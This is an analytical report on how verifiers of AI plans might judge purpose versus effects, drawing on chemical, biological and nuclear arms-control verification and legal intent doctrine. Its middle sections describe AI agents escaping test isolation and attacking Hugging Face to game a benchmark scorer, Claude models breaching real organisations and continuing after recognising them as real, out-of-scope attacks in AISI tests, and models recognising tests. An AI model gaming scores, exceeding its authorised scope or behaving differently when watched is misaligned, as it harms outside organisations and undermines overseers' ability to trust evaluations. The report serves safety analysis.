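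When reviewing an application, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Under an earlier version of the programme, OpenAI could ask organisations about their security capabilities and the defensive work they wanted to do. SecurityBrief UK also lists account security, monitoring and restrictions on approved use among Daybreak's controls.

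OpenAI initially gave an even smaller group access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group consisted of people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. OpenAI declined to name the members and said it would monitor how the model performed with them before giving more people access.

The applicant still declares the intended use. But the applicant now has a verified identity and an account to lose, so lying is riskier than it is on an anonymous order form, and the declaration deserves more trust.

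Vetting gives the verifier much less information about any particular plan than about the user. In one OpenAI product, approved users turn on reduced refusals with a toggle, which shows only that they want fewer refusals. Monitoring may catch a request that departs from the approved work, though perhaps only after the model has carried it out. Vetting also exempts users from some ordinary safeguards, so a vetting mistake can let through requests that those safeguards would have stopped.

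In the laboratory, vetting would confirm that the manufacturer exists and has a licence. It wouldn't reveal that a thief had taken over the manufacturer's account, or that an employee planned to keep one of the batches.

The incidents of 2026 are an extreme test of vetting because almost any vetting programme would have approved the organisations that set the tasks. These were OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which were measuring how dangerous AI systems had become.

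### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

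OpenAI's early explanation, which The Decoder repeated, was that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked.

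Some agents had tasks that nobody could complete. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI had not set up that check. Many agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer that would help them cheat.

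The investigators had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
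| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the primary motive in about 60 per cent of cases, and solutions or records in about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate.

None of these reasons is a wish to hurt Hugging Face, so a purpose check for sabotage or extortion would have found nothing. OpenAI's purpose, to measure what its models could do, would also have passed. But the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

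A purpose check with access to this reasoning and the limits of the task could have blocked the attack. The only-for rule based on Tschantz and colleagues' definition would have been enough, because breaking into Hugging Face was not part of solving the task through the specified flaw. Of the 2026 incidents, this one probably best supports the use of purpose checks.

The agents' aims were hard to determine even after the attack. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first reviewer didn't make the deception clear, and a second suggested that the behaviour might be less worrying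 because other agents had approved it.

A purpose check that relied on a language model could make the same mistake. Cotra told Axios that the investigators didn't believe the model had deceived them but couldn't confirm it (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

An outcome check would have needed information showing that the agents could reach Hugging Face's private systems and that the company hadn't given permission. A list of permitted websites would not have been enough, because Hugging Face lets the public download many of its files. The verifier would also have had to check the agents' actions as they went along, because they developed the attack over several days and there was no complete plan to approve at the start.

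ARIA's comparison with doing nothing would have worked badly here, even if engineers had adapted the formula to count break-ins instead of injuries. Hundreds of agents were already attacking by the time a late recruit arrived, so the break-in would almost certainly have happened without it. The formula would therefore have cleared nearly every late recruit, just as it cleared both laboratories that supplied the same poisoner. A flat rule against entering private systems without permission would have excluded them all.

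Cotra argues that the agents' aims still matter. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will try their hardest to find the gaps. This is a strong argument for training AI systems to have different aims. It is a weaker argument for checking the purpose of each plan, because that requires a reliable way to identify the agents' aims.

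### A test that everyone thought was sealed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, in six runs altogether.

The models' task was to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the models did have internet access, without either company knowing, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment.

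The most serious breach came from Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model obtained several hundred rows of the real company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing it would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

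A purpose check would not have flagged these runs, because the models were trying to do what Anthropic had asked. Anthropic found no evidence in them of a model pursuing its own goal, and it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' aims. Anthropic has a reason to prefer that explanation, and Opus 4.7's decision to carry on fits it less well than the rest of what happened.

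What each model believed mattered more. A check that refused any attack on a system the model believed to be real would have stopped Opus 4.7 once it recognised its target, but not Mythos 5, which had persuaded itself that nothing was real. The check would fail in the same way as the rule that a chatbot may not give advice it "believes" to be harmful.

An outcome check could have failed as well. If the engineers had written the world model from what both companies believed, it would have left out the internet connection, and the verifier could have correctly proved from that model that no outsider would be affected. The check also needed the fact that the connection was live. Ammann proposes looking for observations that don't fit the model while the system runs. That would have helped, because any reply from a machine outside the test would have contradicted the model.

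OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes protections against harmful cyber actions caused by misuse or by misalignment, meaning that the AI system has the wrong aims. Anthropic's incidents don't fit neatly into either category, because nobody misused the models and the main problem was a false belief about the test. A rule about effects can also cover this kind of mistake, as long as the verifier doesn't hold the same false belief.

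### Attacks that nobody requested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. In August 2026 it reported on an exercise that compared two simulated networks, using seven AI models over 122 runs. Some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. IT Brief UK counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 runs, and reported the institute's explanation that the agent had persistently pursued the objective it had been given.

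A check on that objective would have approved the runs. An outcome check would have needed a way to distinguish the simulated network from the outside world, and the information that the people outside hadn't agreed to take part.

In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target depends on.

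The attacks could not harm anyone outside the simulation, so an outcome check with an accurate model of the real world would have been right to approve these runs. It could have refused the attacks only by applying its rules to the simulated suppliers as though they were real. Doing so seems sensible after Anthropic's experience, where everyone was wrong about which systems were simulated. A purpose check would have needed information about which targets the task included, and would have had to detect that the attack served no purpose the testers had authorised.

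A high rate in a simulation doesn't establish how often Astra would do this to real organisations, because a model may behave differently when nothing appears to be at stake. A low rate can also mislead. Transformer quotes Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, as warning that Astra recognised its tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

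### How often does this happen?

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. That is below ARIA's limit of 1 in 10,000, which would allow about 14 harms in that many runs. But the total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had the faulty set-up. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be 1 in 100.

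The total is clearer for AISI's 10 runs out of 122, but they come from one exercise with tasks designed to encourage hacking. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were among about 1,200 that had already found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

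METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically. The Decoder reports that it had already documented dozens more across the major companies. Better logs would help, but researchers would also need to know how many similar plans caused no harm.

False declarations are probably even harder to count. A break-in may leave records that an investigator can find later, although the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed theirs. A customer who lies successfully may never be found out. So the fact that there are more detailed reports about AI systems without a harmful purpose isn't evidence that lying is rarer.

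Incident reports also leave out the harmful plans that safeguards stopped. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. Both companies had switched these protections off to measure what the models could do. A check that stops 99 of 100 harmful plans and a check that misses the only harmful plan it faces each produce one incident report.

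## How treaties and courts judge purpose

Governments had to make rules for dual-use materials long before anyone proposed a verifier for AI plans. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and water companies now use it to disinfect drinking water. A treaty that banned chlorine would do a lot of damage, but one that ignored it would let a government stockpile it for weapons and claim it was for water treatment.

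The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes purpose part of the definition of a chemical weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty's inspections. The OPCW's text of the definition counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

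According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Convention lists the purposes it allows and never defines a weapons purpose. This makes it an only-for rule, which Tschantz and colleagues' definition also allows. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the definition of a chemical weapon is broad so that it covers even poisons nobody has invented yet. The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what inspectors check, but a chemical on none of them can still be a weapon.

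### How a quantity tests a purpose

If the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons only by intention, a government could keep a thousand tonnes of nerve agent and say it was for research. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Convention, describes the definition's clause about types and quantities as an "objective element" that protects against abuse of the part about intent.

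A holder has to satisfy both parts, so it breaks the rule if it keeps too large a stock for a peaceful purpose or any stock for poisoning people. The type of chemical also has to fit the purpose. In the US analysis, police may use some toxic chemicals, but they may not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners.

In a verifier's terms, purpose is a waiver here. Toxic chemicals are forbidden by default but allowed for a permitted purpose, and only in the amount that purpose requires.

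Suppose the manufacturer declares that the toxic intermediate is for 10,000 doses of medicine at 12 milligrams each, or 120 grams in total. If the manufacturer bought 200 grams, made 10,000 doses and has no intermediate left, 80 grams are missing. An inspector can discover this from the purchase records and a set of scales, without judging the manufacturer's honesty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest rules cover Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors at some facilities that make these chemicals must verify that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted any to another use.

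Schedule 2 chemicals have more legitimate uses than Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW's *Schedule 2 PIB Guidelines* list the records that inspectors usually request at plants handling them, including batch records, import and export totals, and analyses of waste. The guidelines also recommend that each plant calculate its mass balance in advance, comparing what came in with what it used, shipped and still has. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may get as little as 48 hours' notice of such an inspection, or 24 hours for a Schedule 1 facility.

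The treaty also sets fixed limits. A country may hold at most 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it or being inspected. The annual limit would catch the chemistry laboratory that splits 120 grams into three batches, because it covers everything made in a year. But it applies to each laboratory separately, so two laboratories could each make 90 grams without an inspection. ARIA's formula has a similar problem when a poisoner uses two suppliers.

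The exemption suits the threat from armies better than the threat from individual criminals. The OPCW says that a few milligrams of some nerve agents can kill, so 90 grams could contain thousands of fatal doses. An army would need far more than that, and its stock would stand out because no peaceful purpose could explain it, but a single poisoner's order might not.

### The same words without inspectors

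The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has a similar test. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspection system, so a government that claims a peaceful justification doesn't have to show anyone its stocks.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. The ban was worded clearly enough, but nobody had the authority to inspect Soviet facilities and count what they held.

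Counting would also be less useful for germs than for chemicals, because a few living bacteria can become kilograms in a fermenter within days. A small stock of bacteria is therefore weak evidence of a peaceful purpose. Inspectors would have to pay more attention to equipment, such as a fermenter much larger than a vaccine programme needs.

Governments negotiated for years over a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a newer attempt that has put verification back on the agenda. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, but they were still arguing over whether verification measures could be legally binding. Their last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December.

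CBW Events also credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. A rule about purpose may influence governments even if nobody checks, though it's hard to know how much of their restraint came from the treaty. An AI system has no reputation among governments to protect, so the treaty's effect on them is little help in deciding what a verifier should check.

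### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material without having to establish what anyone wants it for. Its inspection objective, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of it from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown".

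The IAEA explains that, because of the last phrase, it doesn't have to determine what anyone does with diverted material. An unknown purpose counts against a government in the same way as a military one, so if its plutonium has gone missing, it can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody has found a bomb.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's definition of a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for losses during manufacture. Like the laboratory's distance rule, the definition depends on what someone could do with the material.

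To find out whether material is missing, inspectors check a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 380 and has 62 at the end. It should have 70, so 8 kilograms are missing, which is one significant quantity.

No plant can measure plutonium perfectly, so even an honest plant's accounts rarely show exactly zero missing. Suppose inspectors raise an alarm when more than 4 kilograms seem to be missing. They want to catch 95 per cent of 8-kilogram diversions while wrongly accusing an honest plant only 5 per cent of the time. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation can be at most about 2.4 kilograms. That is 0.6 per cent of the plutonium received by the plant in the example, but only 0.03 per cent for a plant that receives 8,000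 kilograms. If the larger plant's error were 1 per cent, its standard deviation would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Accounting therefore raises false alarms too, but engineers can estimate how many by testing their instruments against known weights. Nobody can do the same for a purpose check, because there's no known standard of honesty to test it against. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which can show that somebody opened a container even when the missing amount is too small to measure.

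The accounts cover only the material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared activities. Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994) describe how the IAEA was by then strengthening its system because it recognised that it also had to provide assurance that countries had no undeclared nuclear activities.

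Even a favourable finding can be narrow. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that the items it safeguarded in India, Israel and Pakistan had "remained in peaceful activities". India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and most experts believe Israel does too. The finding can still be true because it concerns particular materials and facilities, not what these governments want. A verifier's proof about one plan is similarly narrow if the AI system can also act outside the plans it submits.

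### A discrepancy in North Korea and an unfinished file on Syria

North Korea is a good example of successful detection. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste. Plutonium changes slowly as it decays, so chemists can estimate when it was separated. The samples indicated several operations over several years. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement.

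The inspectors didn't need evidence about why North Korea's government had made the extra plutonium to show that its declaration was false. But exposing the false declaration didn't stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A verifier that can refuse a plan has a power these inspectors lacked.

Syria is a clearer failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. In 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, so Syria had evidently not given up everything.

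The OPCW reports that its inspectors found numerous gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration over 11 years, until the fall of the Assad government gave it a new chance to resolve them. In April 2026 the OPCW (2026) still referred to 26 outstanding issues in Syria's declarations. It agreed with the new authorities that Syria lacked the money and expertise to finish the job alone.

The Syrian accounts didn't add up, but inspectors couldn't establish where the missing chemicals were while the government was obstructing them. The Convention lets any member demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A verifier could at least treat an unexplained discrepancy as a reason to refuse the next plan.

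### Choosing experiments by their likely results

US rules on dual-use biology apply before an experiment takes place, so applying them is closer to a verifier's job. Under the US government's May 2024 policy for federally funded research, an experiment fell into the first category if it met three tests. It had to involve an agent or toxin within the policy's scope. It also had to be one that researchers could reasonably anticipate would have one of nine results, such as making the agent easier to transmit or helping it resist treatment. And they had to have reason to anticipate that somebody could misuse the knowledge or products with little or no modification.

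A second category covered experiments that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic.

Under the policy, a result was "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Results they thought possible but very unlikely did not qualify. A researcher who hoped only to make a better vaccine would still need a review if experts expected the experiment to produce a more transmissible virus.

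Purpose mattered later, when reviewers weighed an experiment's risks against its expected benefits. They might approve the vaccine work with extra precautions but reject the same manipulation if it would teach nothing useful. This order seems sensible for a verifier too. Likely effects would determine which plans get reviewed, so an innocent explanation couldn't keep a dangerous plan out of review.

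On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. Officials missed the early September deadline, leaving laboratories with a suspension but no permanent replacement policy.

The order's definition covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, most of them similar to the earlier nine. The words "seek or achieve" cover both purpose and effect, so the definition includes a laboratory that tries and fails to make a virus more transmissible, and one that makes a virus more transmissible by accident. But "achieve" is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows what an experiment will achieve until it's over. The 2024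 policy's test of reasonable anticipation is much easier for a verifier to use.

### A poisoner before the Supreme Court

An American court has had to apply the general purpose criterion to a poisoning case. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on her friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after discovering that the friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Revenge is not a permitted purpose, so on a literal reading Bond's chemicals were chemical weapons.

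In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for Bond. The majority held that Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover an ordinary local assault. Justice Scalia agreed that she should win, but on constitutional grounds. He thought the text plainly covered what she had done.

A definition that depends on purpose can cover cases its drafters did not foresee. The judges could narrow the definition after seeing such a case, but a verifier would apply it literally. In Bond's case that would have been harmless or even useful, because the verifier would have refused to supply her. However, engineers who copied the definition into a specification would need to decide in advance how to treat someone who wants to poison rats.

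### Intent and reasonable care

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A laboratory worker who sends the compound to a poisoner acts with purpose if they want the victim to die, and with knowledge if they are practically certain that the victim will die. They are reckless if they consciously ignore a serious risk, and negligent if they don't notice one that a reasonable person would have noticed.

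Negligence is an objective standard. The court compares what the worker did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a worker can be negligent while meaning well. The other three depend on the worker's state of mind, which courts usually have to infer from circumstances. Quantity is often part of the evidence. For example, a large amount of an illegal drug can help convince a jury that its owner meant to sell it.

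Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a licence check costs the laboratory $100 per order and would prevent one poisoning in every 1,000 orders, and a court values each poisoning at $10 million. The expected loss from skipping the check is $10,000 per order, so the laboratory would be negligent to skip it.

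Now suppose that a risk of 2 in 10,000 remains after the check, which is twice ARIA's limit. The expected loss is $2,000. If refusing the order would cost the manufacturer and its patients $50,000, the formula doesn't require the laboratory to refuse. ARIA's limit does. Both are tests of effects, but negligence takes account of what a refusal costs and a fixed limit doesn't. (Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and many don't use it at all.)

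Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should hold AI systems to objective standards. Many legal rules make liability depend on intention, and they say current AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do. A company could therefore escape these rules by letting an AI system do something that would make the company liable if an employee did it on purpose. They compare AI systems to agents who act for somebody else and create risks, and argue that the people and companies who design, deploy and use these systems should be responsible for keeping those risks reasonable.

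Their position allows some talk of intention. Courts can presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and Ayres and Balkin would allow a similar presumption for AI systems. But this means inferring intention from the outside, by judging consequences, so nobody has to look for it inside the system.

Ashton takes a different view in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022). He points out that some acts are crimes only when done for certain reasons. An AI system with a broad objective may find its own way to achieve it. Ashton argues that without a definition of intent that applies to algorithms, nobody can tell the system not to commit these crimes or establish that it has committed one. He therefore proposes definitions based on legal ideas of intent, without claiming that an algorithm deserves blame. Ward and colleagues' later definition could serve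 the same purpose.

Spoofing, a form of market manipulation, is a good test of this argument. A spoofer places large orders that they intend to cancel, so that other traders will think the price is about to move. A flat limit on cancellations would punish honest traders, who also cancel many orders when prices change. US law therefore defines spoofing by whether the trader intended to cancel the order when they placed it. The harm consists partly of an intention, as in Lillehammer's case of humiliation.

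Courts can sometimes find that intention in the person who ordered the software. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US spoofing law, used programs that placed and cancelled orders within fractions of a second. On one exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders were filled but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. These rates were suggestive, but his programmer's testimony that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" showed what the programs were for. The appeal court upheld his conviction in 2017.

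Judges have also disagreed about whose mind to examine. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerned a company whose program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the trading platform. The court had to decide whether the company knew that the buyers were making a mistake. The majority asked whether the programmer who wrote the software knew, and found that he didn't. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

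The majority's approach suits software that does exactly what its programmer wrote, but works less well for an AI system that learned its behaviour. In the attack on Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to break in, so its staff's intentions would explain very little. A court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to isolate the agents, as Ayres and Balkin recommend. It could also ask what the agents were trying to do, as Ashton recommends, but the investigators had difficulty separating the agents' motives, which suggests that the answer would often be uncertain.

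The disagreement is therefore mostly about a limited group of harms, such as fraud and spoofing. A rule that ignores intention will miss some of these offences or punish some honest behaviour, so whoever writes the rule has to use a definition of intention, such as Ashton's, or accept those errors. An objective standard can deal with a poisoning or a break-in whatever the AI system intended.

### Deciding before anything has happened

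Courts and inspectors have more time than a verifier. They can compare several years of records and return when an answer doesn't make sense. A verifier usually has to decide before there are any records of the plan's effects. It can get some of this evidence by approving the plan in stages.

Courts can also punish false declarations, so a declaration has some value even before anyone checks it. Suppose a purpose check catches 95 per cent of false declarations, and a poisoner who fails can try again under another name. Over 14 independent attempts, the poisoner has a better than even chance of getting through at least once. If the first failure leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 5 per cent. A verifier that relies on declarations therefore needs institutions that can identify and punish people who lie to it.

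Courts also have the advantage of witnesses, such as Coscia's programmer, and an AI system's own account of its aims is a poor substitute. But engineers can run the same system many times and change one fact each time, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention, whereas a court cannot rerun a defendant's decision.

Refusing a plan or an export license also does much less harm than convicting someone, so a lower standard of proof makes sense. American prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt because the defendant may go to prison. When a chemical company applies to export a dual-use compound, a licensing official can ask who the customer is and refuse because of a suspicion that would never convince a jury. Licensing is the part of the law most like a verifier.

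But wrongful refusals still cause resentment. CBW Events reports that some importing countries in the biological weapons talks want to be able to challenge refused export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the right to decide for themselves. Governments have disagreed about this for decades. If a verifier refused a manufacturer's order because of its suspected purpose, the manufacturer would have the same complaint and would need a way to appeal to a person who can look at the evidence.
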